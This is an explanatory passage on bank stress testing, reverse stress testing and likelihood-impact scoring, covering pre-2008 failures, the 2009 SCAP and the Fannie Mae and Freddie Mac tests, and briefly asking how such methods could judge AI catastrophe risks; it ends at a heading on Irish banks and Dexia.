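# Stress testing and reverse stress testing for catastrophic scenarios

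## What stress tests, reverse stress tests and likelihood scores do

Banks, insurers and their supervisors use stress testing to work out whether a firm would survive a very bad event. In a stress test, an analyst specifies a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and calculates what it would do to the firm's losses, capital or cash. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with a failure, such as insolvency, and works back to the events that could cause it. Hospitals, transport agencies and many other organisations more often use likelihood scoring, in which they rate each danger by how likely it is and how bad it would be, then rank dangers by the combination. All three methods are candidates for a newer use, judging rare catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence. Most of the evidence on stress tests comes from banks.

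### How losses eat a bank's capital

A bank's assets are mostly loans it has made and securities it has bought. It pays for them largely with borrowed money, such as deposits and bonds, which it must repay in full. The rest of the funding is its capital, which comes from shares its owners bought and profits the bank kept. Capital is therefore a source of funding, equal to the bank's assets minus its debts. People often speak of banks "holding" capital, but Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, against picturing it as cash in a vault.

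A hypothetical bank has $850bn of assets: $200bn of US Treasury bonds, $300bn of home mortgages and $350bn of loans to companies. It owes depositors and bondholders $790bn, so its capital is $60bn. If companies default on $10bn of loans and the bank recovers nothing, its assets fall to $840bn. It still owes $790bn, so the loss reduces its capital to $50bn. If losses exceed $60bn, the bank owes more than it owns.

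Banks expect some borrowers not to repay, and they charge enough interest to cover those losses. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them never to repay. It breaks even by charging a little over 5% interest. With enough past data, banks can arguably estimate these expected losses. They hold capital for unexpected losses, the amount by which actual losses exceed expected ones. Unexpected losses are much harder to predict because they include those caused by large shocks to the whole economy. A stress test is an attempt to estimate them.

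The capital a bank needs depends on what it owns, because a Treasury bond is much less likely to default than a loan to a restaurant chain. Regulators therefore give each class of asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts towards a total called risk-weighted assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists American weights including 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most first mortgages on homes and 100% for most loans to companies. The invented bank's Treasuries add nothing to its risk-weighted assets, its mortgages add $150bn and its company loans add $350bn, for a total of $500bn.

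The usual measure of a bank's strength is its CET1 ratio, which is its common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, which the bank has no obligation to repay. If all of the invented bank's $60bn is CET1, its ratio is 12%.

The ratio can mislead if the weights misstate the assets' risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks held highly rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis partly because they paid more than other assets with the same weight, and the securities then lost far more than expected. As a backstop, American regulators also use an unweighted ratio of capital to total assets, which is about 7% for the invented bank.

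### One bank, forward and backward

Suppose that in a recession scenario the bank loses 7.5% of its company loans ($26.25bn) and 1.25% of its mortgages ($3.75bn), a total of $30bn. Over the same period it earns $12bn before loan losses, so its capital falls by $18bn and the ratio ends at 8.4%.

For the reverse test, the analyst must choose a failure endpoint, the state the exercise assumes the bank has reached. A CET1 ratio of 7% is a natural choice because the Bank for International Settlements' *Minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and adds a "conservation buffer" of 2.5% for all banks. Seven per cent of $500bn is $35bn, so the bank must lose $25bn net to get there. Since $12bn of income would offset part of the losses, gross losses must reach $37bn.

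| $bn | Stress test | Reverse stress test |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Income before losses | 12 | 12 |
| Gross losses | 30 (input) | 37 (result) |
| CET1 at the end | 42 | 35 |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 8.4% (result) | 7.0% (input) |

The calculations leave out tax and dividends and hold risk-weighted assets at $500bn. If the bank also removed the bad loans from that total, the forward result would be about 8.9%.

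The reverse calculation gives the size of the loss but not its cause. Many different events would cost this bank $37bn. Losses on company loans could rise from 7.5% to 9.5% while mortgage losses stayed the same, or company loan losses could stay at their recession-scenario level while mortgage losses nearly tripled to about 3.6%. The bank could also reach 7% with no extra loan losses if its income in the original scenario were $5bn instead of $12bn. A manager who looked only at the forward result might never have considered income. The useful part of a reverse test is finding these possible causes and judging which could really happen.

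The choice of endpoint matters just as much. At 7% the bank is still solvent. Below 4.5%, American rules class it as undercapitalised, so it may not pay dividends and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Getting that low would take gross losses of more than $49.5bn, and wiping out its capital would take $72bn. The loss that would make the bank fail therefore has at least three possible values, depending on the endpoint, and the largest is nearly twice the smallest.

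The US Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) projects how 32 banks would fare over nine quarters of severe recession. Their combined losses come to $708bn, or 5.6% of risk-weighted assets, close to the invented bank's 6%. But they also earn $719bn before loan losses, or 5.7% of risk-weighted assets, against 2.4% for the invented bank. Mainly because of those earnings, their combined CET1 ratio falls only from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, while the invented bank's falls by 3.6 percentage points. The combined ratio recovers to 12.7% by the end of the nine quarters, so the final figure shows almost none of the stress. Results also vary widely between banks, and First Citizens' ratio falls from 11.2% to 6.7%.

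### Running out of capital and running out of cash

A bank can fail while its assets are still worth more than its debts. Depositors can ask for their money at any time, but the bank has lent most of it out for years at a time. If too many ask at once, the bank cannot pay, even if its loans are sound. Farag and colleagues call a bank "balance sheet insolvent" when its debts exceed its assets, and "cash-flow insolvent" when it cannot make payments as they fall due. Having enough capital is usually called solvency, and having enough cash, or assets that sell quickly for cash, is called liquidity.

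Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, shows how quickly a bank can fail when it runs short of cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew over $40bn on 9 March 2023, and managers expected another $100bn to go the next day. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, traced the failure to several weaknesses: the bank's customers were too alike, too many of its deposits were above the insured limit, and it had put much of a large inflow of new deposits into long-term securities.

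A shortage of capital and a shortage of cash can each cause the other. Depositors who doubt a bank's capital have a reason to withdraw first, since those who wait may not get all their money back. A bank that needs cash quickly may have to sell assets cheaply. If depositors withdrew $290bn from the invented bank, it could sell its $200bn of Treasuries at once but would still need $90bn. Selling $100bn of company loans at 90 cents on the dollar would raise the rest but cost the bank $10bn, a sixth of its capital, even if no borrower had defaulted.

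Covi and Škrinjarić (2025) note in *Measuring the stability of the banking system* that stress testers have usually treated solvency and liquidity separately, and they build a model that joins the two. It helps to check which one a stress test result covers, because a bank that passes a capital test may still be unable to withstand a run.

### What each test is for, and who uses it

The simplest exercise is a sensitivity test, in which the analyst changes one variable and holds the others constant. Each extra percentage point of losses on the invented bank's company loans costs $3.5bn and takes 70 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) off its CET1 ratio. The test is quick to calculate and shows where the bank is fragile, but in a real recession several variables move at once.

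A scenario test changes several variables together, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, giving each a value that fits one consistent account of events. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, requires in *Stress testing* (2026) that scenarios be "sufficiently severe but plausible", meaning much worse than normal times yet believable enough that a board will act on the result. It also calls for a narrative explaining how the scenario captures the bank's risks, and a documented reason for leaving out any material risk.

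A scenario test only shows what happens in the scenario someone chose, and a reverse stress test is meant to find scenarios nobody chose. *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) describes one that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand ran with its banks in 2024. Each bank started from a set capital outcome and looked for a plausible scenario, fitted to its own business, that would lead there. It then ran the scenario through its models and adjusted the severity until the result roughly matched that outcome. Several banks concluded that a combination of events was the most likely way to breach their capital minimums, and most included a geopolitical event. Some also modelled large rises in their funding costs, through which a cash shortage can reduce a bank's capital.

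The Basel Committee expects banks to report stress test results regularly to their boards and senior managers, including the main assumptions and significant limitations. Boards and senior managers should use the results, where appropriate, to set risk limits, plan capital and funding, decide on new products and prepare for recovery or winding-up. Supervisors can respond to a weak result by requiring the bank to hold more capital or reduce its risk. If the result relies on mitigating actions the bank says it would take under stress, such as selling a business, supervisors should consider whether those actions fit its recovery plan. Authorities responsible for the whole financial system use the same results to look for weaknesses that many banks share.

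### Scoring by likelihood and impact

Unlike these tests, likelihood scoring needs a probability to get started. An assessor lists the risks, gives each one a likelihood band and an impact band, and looks up the combination on a grid. On the common five-by-five version, both scales run from 1 to 5 and the score is their product. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, scores safety risks on such a grid. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, offers one to rail operators in its *Risk matrix* as an easy way to rate hazards consistently and direct resources to the highest-rated ones.

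Multiplying the scores can rank very different events equally. A "rare" catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, and an "almost certain" but negligible event scores 5 × 1 = 5. NZTA defines "rare" as not in the next 50 years and "almost certain" as more than ten times a year. Its "catastrophic" category includes a death, and "negligible" covers an injury that needs no medical attention. The minor injury is therefore at least 500 times as frequent as the death, and the two deserve the same rank only if the death is worse by the ratio of their frequencies. The grid uses a factor of five for both frequency and severity.

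In NZTA's worked example, a derailment that causes moderate property damage is "possible" and scores 9, while one that kills somebody is "rare" and scores 5. Assessors usually keep the higher score, so the derailment is listed with its rating for property damage. NZTA adds that an assessor may focus on the rating for the worst consequence instead.

For everyday hazards this may do little harm. A rail operator that has logged minor injuries for years knows which band they belong in, and a rough ranking is often all it needs. The method requires someone to be able to place each event in a band, using either a record of similar events or a model of components that have their own failure records. The impact scale also has to separate the outcomes that matter, but on NZTA's scale one death and ten thousand deaths both score 5.

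A likelihood band described in words is still a claim about frequency. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands that are purely verbal, roughly numerical or exact, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year on one site. *Risk Matrix* (2023), from the English health trust RDaSH, describes "rare" as something that "will probably never happen", and an assessor needs some reason to believe that before choosing the rating.

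### The problem with AI catastrophes

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no historical data on the events that worry people most. For example, there is no known case of an AI model helping someone release an engineered virus that killed thousands, so nobody can count how often this happens. Banks face a milder form of this problem. The Basel Committee accepts that scenarios may have to depart from past events when historical data contain no severe crisis, but a bank can at least calculate what an imagined recession would do to loans it already holds. An AI developer would also have to decide what counts as failure when the people harmed are outsiders and the damage might barely affect its own accounts.

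Would such a developer judge and control these risks better by working forward from severe scenarios or backward from an assumed catastrophe than by scoring each risk for likelihood and impact?

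## Choosing a severe scenario: why banks' own tests before 2008 were too mild

A forward test is only as severe as its scenario. Its designers must decide whether to copy a past crisis or imagine a new one, how far prices and incomes should fall, how long the trouble should last and how many things should go wrong at once. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks made these choices themselves, and supervisors later examined how they had done so.

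The most important findings come from the Basel Committee and the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of regulators from the main banking countries. The committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) starts with an account of what went wrong. The group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) draws on meetings with eleven of the largest banks and securities firms in November 2007. For the group's later *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), twenty firms assessed their own practices and supervisors checked the answers.

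According to the Basel Committee, the scenarios that banks called "severe" before the crisis typically produced estimated losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and usually much less. Even if the invented bank earned its $12bn of income in a single year, a quarter's earnings would be $3bn. Losing that much would lower its CET1 ratio from 12% to 11.4%. The recession scenario in the earlier example cost the same bank $30bn before income.

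### Copying the past

The easiest way to build a scenario is to take a past crisis and ask what a repeat would cost today. Nobody can call such an event impossible, and the records show how prices, interest rates and defaults moved together. But the Basel Committee found that the past episodes banks used had been shorter and milder than the crisis that came, and contained no information about products introduced since.

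Banks' largest losses came from a new product built from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Banks bundled these loans into securities, then bundled the securities again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), whose investors took losses in a fixed order. Holders of the top layer, the super-senior tranche, lost nothing until everyone below them had lost everything. The Senior Supervisors Group found that concentrated exposure to subprime securities was the main source of loss at its eleven firms up to the end of 2007, and that some firms had kept large super-senior holdings without understanding the risks.

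Suppose a CDO holds $100m of assets and its junior investors absorb the first $30m of losses.

| Losses on the CDO's assets | Loss to junior investors | Loss to super-senior holders |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $10m | none |
| $20m | $20m | none |
| $30m | $30m | none |
| $40m | $30m | $10m (14% of their $70m) |
| $60m | $30m | $30m (43% of their $70m) |

An analyst who tried losses of 10%, 20% and 30% would have reported three times that the super-senior tranche was safe. Halving the severity of a scenario roughly halves the loss on an ordinary loan book, but it can remove the loss on this tranche altogether, so a mild test shows no sign of trouble. The table understates the danger, because the tranche's market price starts to fall as the cushion beneath it shrinks, before the tranche itself takes any loss.

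Super-senior tranches had no price history from a bad period. Some firms used the price history of corporate bonds instead, because rating agencies had given both their top grade, Aaa. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms basing their shocks on historical data in this way badly underestimated the risk.

Several firms that suffered losses had also based their stress tests on the same data as value-at-risk, banks' everyday measure of trading risk. Value-at-risk uses past price movements to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days, say one in a hundred. A stress test is supposed to cover those few days, but tests based on the same data "provided no new information", as the group put it. When firms recalculated value-at-risk with data from the turmoil, it rose by 30% to 80% at most of them and at least tripled at the top of the range. In the third quarter of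 2007, firms reported between two and sixteen days on which losses exceeded value-at-risk. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed a one-in-a-hundred measure less than once a quarter on average.

David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* in August 2007 that his firm was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, calculated how rare such moves would be if daily losses followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). A loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in the age of the universe, and a loss of 25 would occur once in 6 × 10¹²⁴ ages of the universe. Since Goldman had seen several within a week or so, the sensible conclusion is that the normal distribution was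 the wrong model.

The same error would make a likelihood score unreliable. The Basel Committee concluded from the crisis that estimating the probability of a stress event in advance is "problematic", because the statistical relationships used to estimate it tend to break down under stress. An assessor who scored likelihood from the same calm years of prices would have put the events of August 2007 in the lowest band.

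### How long the trouble lasts

Banks also assumed that any trouble would be short. They expected markets in structured products such as CDOs to stay open or, if they seized up, to recover soon. One of the eleven firms chose a brief shock because it expected to sell down its positions in that time. The supervisors called this assumption unrealistic.

The length of a cash test greatly affects its result. Suppose lenders and depositors withdraw $20bn a week from the invented bank, which pays them by selling its $200bn of Treasuries. It has $160bn left after two weeks, $120bn after four and nothing after ten. When the Senior Supervisors Group asked firms about their cash tests in late 2008, one was using two weeks for a market-wide shock and a month for trouble confined to the firm. Another was using horizons of between three months and a year.

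But a longer horizon does not always make a test more severe. A bank that could survive a year of slow outflows might not survive a run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's. One firm in the 2008 interviews modelled a run by all its depositors and concluded that the run's speed would be limited mainly by practical problems, such as a crashed website or empty cash machines. Prices of traded securities also fall within days, while borrowers take months or years to default. The Basel Committee gave this difference as one reason banks found it hard to combine market losses and loan losses in one scenario.

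### What goes wrong together

Most banks did not try to test trading and loan losses together. Tests of trading losses were well established, but banks had only recently begun testing loan losses, with the international capital rules called Basel II. In 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) still described methods for combining the two as at an early stage, according to *Not stressed enough*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. At many banks, separate units tested separate business lines, and nobody added up the results. The Basel Committee gave the example of banks whose retail lenders were already cutting back on subprime mortgages while their traders were still optimistic about securities that depended on the same loans.

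If one team tests loan losses and another tests funding costs, both can report a pass even though the bank would fail if the two happened together. In the recession scenario, the invented bank's CET1 ratio fell to 8.4%. Suppose instead that its lenders and depositors demand an extra percentage point of interest for a year on the $790bn it owes them, which costs $7.9bn. With no loan losses, the bank's $12bn of income covers that and the ratio rises to 12.8%. If both happen, capital falls to $34.1bn and the ratio to 6.8%, below the 7% used earlier as a point of failure. In practice the two are likely to happen together, since people charge more to lend to a bank that they think is losing money.

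The Basel Committee traced a longer chain of this kind through the crisis. Mortgage defaults pushed down the prices of CDOs and exposed flaws in banks' models for valuing them. Investors stopped buying, and banks were left holding loans they had meant to sell. Because nobody knew who would end up with the losses, banks refused to lend to one another and hoarded cash. Firms that needed cash then sold whatever they could still trade, which pushed down prices in other markets.

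Banks' tests also left out some of their commitments. Some banks had set up off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought long-term assets with short-term borrowing. When the short-term lenders withdrew, banks had to honour promises to fund some vehicles, and they supported others with no legal duty to do so because they feared for their reputations. Banks' hedges also proved unreliable. Banks had bought protection on structured securities from specialist insurers known as monolines, whose own finances worsened as the securities did. A scenario that leaves every hedge intact excludes this kind of shared cause, in which one event or weakness disables several safeguards at once.

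### Scenarios that managers would not believe

Some risk staff imagined worse events but struggled to get others to take them seriously. The Basel Committee found that banks' hypothetical scenarios were generally moderate, and that boards and senior managers often considered extreme or innovative ones implausible. Risk managers told the Senior Supervisors Group that the larger the shock they proposed, the less plausible it seemed to senior managers and the people running the businesses.

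The usual standard of "severe but plausible" makes it easy to choose a scenario that is too mild. Whoever decides what is plausible can limit how severe the scenario is, and in a bank that person may run a business that would shrink after a bad result. The group noted that senior managers' support was particularly valuable when a test revealed a weakness that was expensive to fix because the firm would have to pay for hedging or turn away business. Managers also have the most reason to judge a scenario far-fetched in those cases.

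Even when staff ran a test, it did not necessarily change anything. At some banks, the risk department worked alone and business units did not find its analysis credible. The Basel Committee found that most banks did not use their tests to question how quickly they could raise capital, or whether they could sell or hedge positions in a crisis. A scenario looks much less dangerous to a bank that takes these mitigating actions for granted. Among banks with large exposures to the crisis, those that fared comparatively well had senior managers who took an active interest in stress testing and used the results in strategic decisions.

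The crisis only partly changed managers' minds. In 2009 firms were still telling the Senior Supervisors Group that a scenario had to be credible to influence management, so the most common tests still applied extreme events from history. Adding 2008 to that history would make the tests harsher, but they still left out products and events without a precedent.

### Haldane's three explanations, and UBS

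Haldane attributed the mild scenarios to disaster myopia, network externalities and misaligned incentives. UBS, the Swiss bank, is a useful test case for these explanations because it published its own account of its losses. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary in *Risk*, puts its subprime write-downs at $18.7bn for 2007 and another $19bn for the first quarter of 2008. The bank blamed lack of attention, overconfidence and poor risk management procedures. Its account deals with positions and losses only up to the end of 2007, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, so it covers about half of the total.

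Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the risk of disaster more and more as the last one recedes. Haldane pointed out that financial crises come roughly once a decade, as with the stock market crash of 1987, the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the credit crisis of 2007. *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*, an article in *Risk*, reported his suggestion that risk managers forget, and their models leave out, whatever happened more than ten years ago. They would then be judging risk from a sample of unusually mild conditions.

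The idea that banks forget past crises fits UBS's overconfidence well enough, but it has two gaps. First, nobody could have forgotten how subprime CDOs behaved in a housing slump, because nobody had ever seen it. Second, some people at UBS had noticed that something was wrong. Its in-house asset manager, Dillon Read Capital Management, opened in June 2006, and within six months people inside the bank were questioning its performance. Forgetting does not explain why a bank would fail to act on such a warning.

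A network externality here is a loss that one bank suffers because of what others do. A bank cannot calculate it from its own books because the loss depends on who else holds the same assets and who has lent to whom. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, for example, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt, faced withdrawals of more than $40bn, about two-thirds of its assets. Investors then pulled money from similar funds, which quickly stopped buying the short-term debt of other financial firms.

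Network effects may help to explain why UBS lost more in a single quarter of 2008 than in all of 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), which regulated the bank, described trouble that began with subprime mortgages, spread to the rest of the American housing market, and then affected securities backed by car loans and aircraft leases. Network effects do not explain why UBS held such large positions. Other firms faced the same markets and did better. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some had identified the main risks as early as mid-2006 and had up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still affordable.

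Haldane illustrated misaligned incentives with an account of seminars that the Bank of England and the FSA held with financial firms a few years before the crisis. The stresses that the firms routinely tested turned out to be very modest. The officials wondered whether the cause was disaster myopia or the difficulty of modelling network effects, but one of those present said that nobody had a reason to test anything worse, because risk managers knew that a really severe shock would bring a government rescue. Haldane argued that the expectation of rescue weakens discipline most at the banks whose failure would do most harm, because governments are least able to let those banks fail.

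None of the three failings that UBS admitted to was a bet on being rescued. This is weak evidence either way, because a bank would be unlikely to admit such a bet to its shareholders. The incentives created by pay are better documented. The Senior Supervisors Group found that many firms had set their bonus pools as a percentage of net revenue, without deducting many expenses or the cost of capital and cash. Someone paid on that basis gains from a larger position but gets nothing for proposing a scenario that justifies a smaller one.

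Incentives seem to be the strongest of the three explanations because only they account for why managers rejected severe scenarios that their own staff had proposed. Myopia probably helped by letting managers sincerely believe those scenarios were implausible. The reviews do not give enough detail on individual firms to separate the effects of incentives and myopia.

### Checks a bank could have run in 2006

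A quick check on a scenario's severity is to compare the projected loss with the bank's earnings. If the loss in the worst scenario is less than three months' profit, either the bank is extraordinarily safe or the scenario is not severe, and the bank's managers should find out which.

Another check is to keep raising the shock until something fails. The Basel Committee recommends that banks include hypothetical extreme values as well as the worst values on record. For the CDO above, this means raising the assumed losses beyond 30%, the point at which the super-senior tranche starts to lose money. The analyst can then ask what would have to happen for losses to reach that level, which leads towards a reverse stress test. Only two firms told the Senior Supervisors Group they were running reverse stress tests in 2009.

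It also helps to check where the test's data came from. If the stress test uses the same price series as value-at-risk, it will confirm what value-at-risk already shows. If it uses prices for a different product with the same credit rating, the results apply to that product and not to the one the bank owns. The Basel Committee suggests running some scenarios in which the model's statistical relationships no longer hold.

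Some checks need no model. Several firms told the supervisors that it had been useful to go back to looking at the size of their holdings before subtracting hedges. Several had recorded no risk on trades that paired a bond with insurance against its default, because they assumed the two prices would keep moving together. A firm can also sell a small part of a position to see what price it gets. After the turmoil began, the better-performing firms were more likely to do this, while weaker ones kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near their full price.

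Benchmarking is harder to do well. The Basel Committee asks banks to compare their stress tests with others inside and outside the bank. Before 2008, internal comparison might have brought a bank's retail lenders and subprime traders together. But comparison with other banks could have done harm, because most of them were also running mild scenarios and a bank with a typical one would have felt reassured. The committee replaced its 2009 principles with higher-level ones in 2018, according to Mondaq's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Updated Stress Testing Principles*.

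### The charge of hindsight

Everyone who reviewed these tests knew how the crisis had turned out. Analysts can always make a scenario worse, and a bank that refused every position it could lose money on would not lend. The Senior Supervisors Group partly accepted this, writing that nobody can expect stress tests to anticipate the scale of every future shock. Its evidence is also limited. It spoke to eleven firms, after losses had begun, and claimed only that certain practices "may be associated" with better or worse results. Some of the firms that did well may have been lucky or had little interest in mortgages.

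Some firms even decided afterwards that they had been too pessimistic. They had assumed that trading in residential mortgages would stop completely, or that companies would draw heavily on their credit lines, and neither turned out as bad as they had feared. But as the Senior Supervisors Group pointed out, these firms had survived, so their data could not show what happens to a failing firm. Most large institutions had also received some form of official help, without which the outcome would presumably have been worse.

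Banks could not reasonably have been expected to guess the right numbers, but they had much less excuse for how they built their tests. In 2006 a bank could have seen that its severe scenario cost less than one quarter's profit, that its stress test and its value-at-risk used the same data, and that nobody had added up its exposure to subprime mortgages. An analyst could also have found the risk in CDOs without foreseeing the actual losses. For the CDO in the table, any scenario with losses above $30m would have shown that the super-senior tranche could lose money, and the bank could then have decided how much of it to own.

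## Turning a scenario into losses, and the record of official bank tests

Since the crisis, supervisors have run their own stress tests instead of relying on the banks'. They apply the same scenario to every large bank at once and publish the results. A scenario consists of paths for variables such as unemployment, house prices and share prices, and turning those paths into a capital ratio takes several steps.

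### From a recession to a capital ratio

The recession in the earlier example cost the invented bank $30bn on two kinds of loan. Large banks usually also issue credit cards and trade securities, so a more typical bank shows the steps better. Suppose a second bank has the same $60bn of CET1 capital, $500bn of risk-weighted assets and $12bn of income, and also loses $30bn. It has $200bn of mortgages, $50bn of credit card debt, $150bn of company loans and a trading desk.

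The analyst starts with the path of the economy. In the American scenario for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, while house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices 39% and share prices 58%. Supervisors use statistical models of past loans to estimate how many borrowers would default in such conditions and how much the bank would recover. The loss rate is the share of loans that default multiplied by the share of each defaulted loan that the bank loses.

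Suppose 10% of mortgages default and the bank loses 40% of each one after selling the house. It then loses 4% of its mortgage lending, or $8bn. Card debt has no collateral, so if 25% of it defaults and the bank recovers only a fifth of that, it loses 20%, or $10bn. If 12% of company loans default and the bank recovers half, it loses 6%, or $9bn. For the trading desk, the analyst revalues every holding at the scenario's prices, and may also assume that a large trading partner defaults. If the trading losses are $3bn, the bank's total loss is $30bn.

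The next step is to project income after expenses, which is hard because a small error in any of the large numbers involved has a big effect on the remainder. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve projected $1,270bn of net interest income and $995bn of fees and other income, less $1,546bn of expenses, which leaves $719bn. If expenses were 5% higher, the banks would have $77bn less. That is 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in their combined CET1 ratio over the test.

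Finally, the analyst tracks capital through time, because losses usually arrive before income recovers. The typical bank's three years might look like this:

| $bn | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before losses | | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Losses | | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| CET1 capital | 60 | 49 | 39 | 42 |
| CET1 ratio | 12.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

The bank's capital ratio ends at 8.4%, but the figure to compare with the 4.5% minimum is its low point of 7.8%, because depositors who see the ratio falling in the second year may not wait for the third before withdrawing their money. At 7.8% the bank has $16.5bn more capital than the minimum requires, so it passes.

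Much of the judgement goes into the loss rates. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports the rates from the first big official American test. Applying the 2009 and 2026 rates to the typical bank, with the same income and trading loss, gives quite different results.

| | Example | 2009 rates | 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages ($200bn) | 4% = $8bn | 8.8% = $17.6bn | 1.5% = $3bn |
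| Credit cards ($50bn) | 20% = $10bn | 22.5% = $11.25bn | 17.1% = $8.55bn |
| Company loans ($150bn) | 6% = $9bn | 6.1% = $9.15bn | 9.0% = $13.5bn |
| Trading | $3bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| Total | $30bn | $41bn | $28.05bn |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 8.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

House prices fall by a little under 30% in the 2009 scenario and by 30% in the 2026 one, but the mortgage loss rate is almost six times as high in 2009 because the loans were worse. Supervisors in 2009 expected losses of 3% to 4% on prime mortgages and 21% to 28% on subprime ones. Many borrowers also owed more than their houses were worth before the test began. A scenario with equally large shocks can therefore be much milder for a particular bank, which is a reason to look at projected losses as well as the size of the shocks.

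### The American test of 2009

American regulators ran the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) between February and May 2009, when investors doubted that the largest banks would survive. It covered 19 banks that held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Regulators gave the banks two scenarios and a range of loss rates for each type of loan, asked them to estimate their losses over two years, and checked the estimates against their own benchmarks. They published each bank's results, although they normally keep examinations confidential.

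The harsher of the two scenarios was too mild on unemployment in 2009 but too severe on house prices and growth. The regulators' white paper of April 2009 put average unemployment at 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%. The scenario had house prices falling by 22% and then another 7%, but they fell by only a few per cent a year. The economy shrank by about 2.6% in 2009 instead of 3.3%, and grew by nearly 3% in 2010 instead of 0.5%. The steep fall assumed for house prices more than made up for the low unemployment figure in the first year.

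Projected losses came to $599bn. The projected two-year loss rate on loans was 9.1%, higher than American commercial banks had recorded in any two years since 1921, including the worst of the Depression. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with Tier 1 common capital, a forerunner of CET1, above 4% of risk-weighted assets and total Tier 1 capital above 6%.

The 19 banks had $412.5bn of Tier 1 common capital between them. A rough sum, ignoring tax and dividends, adds $363bn of income after additions to reserves, subtracts the $599bn of losses, and adds back $64bn of losses that banks had already recognised when they bought other lenders. That leaves about $240bn, or 3.1% of risk-weighted assets, $72bn short of the 4% target. But the regulators found a shortfall of $185bn. Nine banks had enough capital and ten did not, and a combined ratio for the whole banking system misses this because it counts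 one bank's surplus against another's gap.

Asset sales, changes in the banks' capital and better first-quarter income had cut the shortfall to $74.6bn by the time regulators published the results. Banks had 30 days to write a plan for raising the rest and until early November to carry it out.

A bank that could not raise the money privately could get it from the US Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) calls this backstop critical to the test's credibility. Without it, announcing that a bank was short of capital might have caused a run on that bank, and investors would have suspected regulators of hiding the worst shortfalls to avoid one. With public money available, regulators could report a large shortfall with less risk of a run, and investors had more reason to believe them when they reported none.

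It is hard to say how much of SCAP's success came from its numbers and how much from the Treasury's promise, which might have reassured investors even if the test had been poor.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before SCAP, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy and guarantee home loans, had taken an official stress test every quarter since 2002. Together they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set their capital using a test that simulated ten years of stressful conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. Economists including Joseph Stiglitz concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

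Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5bn.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since loosened their standards considerably. In the crisis, defaults were four to five times the rate the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter with newer loans, its predicted defaults began to rise substantially in 2005. After they also added variables such as credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income, the test showed a shortage of capital a year before the companies failed.

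The scenario was also a problem, because it had house prices falling 11% from their peak, when the actual fall was 18%. If a lender has to sell a $100,000 house with a $90,000 mortgage, it loses $1,000 after an 11% fall and $8,000 after an 18% fall, before selling costs. OFHEO had also copied the price path from a past regional slump, in which prices rose for the first ten quarters. New mortgages were becoming more likely to default during that time, so the scenario gave borrowers extra equity when they most needed it. With the updated model and the actual price path, the test would have shown a shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the failure.

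Frame and colleagues do not consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, since a test strict enough that no company that passed could ever fail might cost more than the stability is worth. That seems too generous here, because the first ten quarters of rising prices were a poor choice whatever happened later. They also point out that OFHEO tested only loans already on the companies' books, while the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008. A company can therefore pass such a test each quarter while taking on new loans that will later cause it to fail.

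### Irish banks and Dexia

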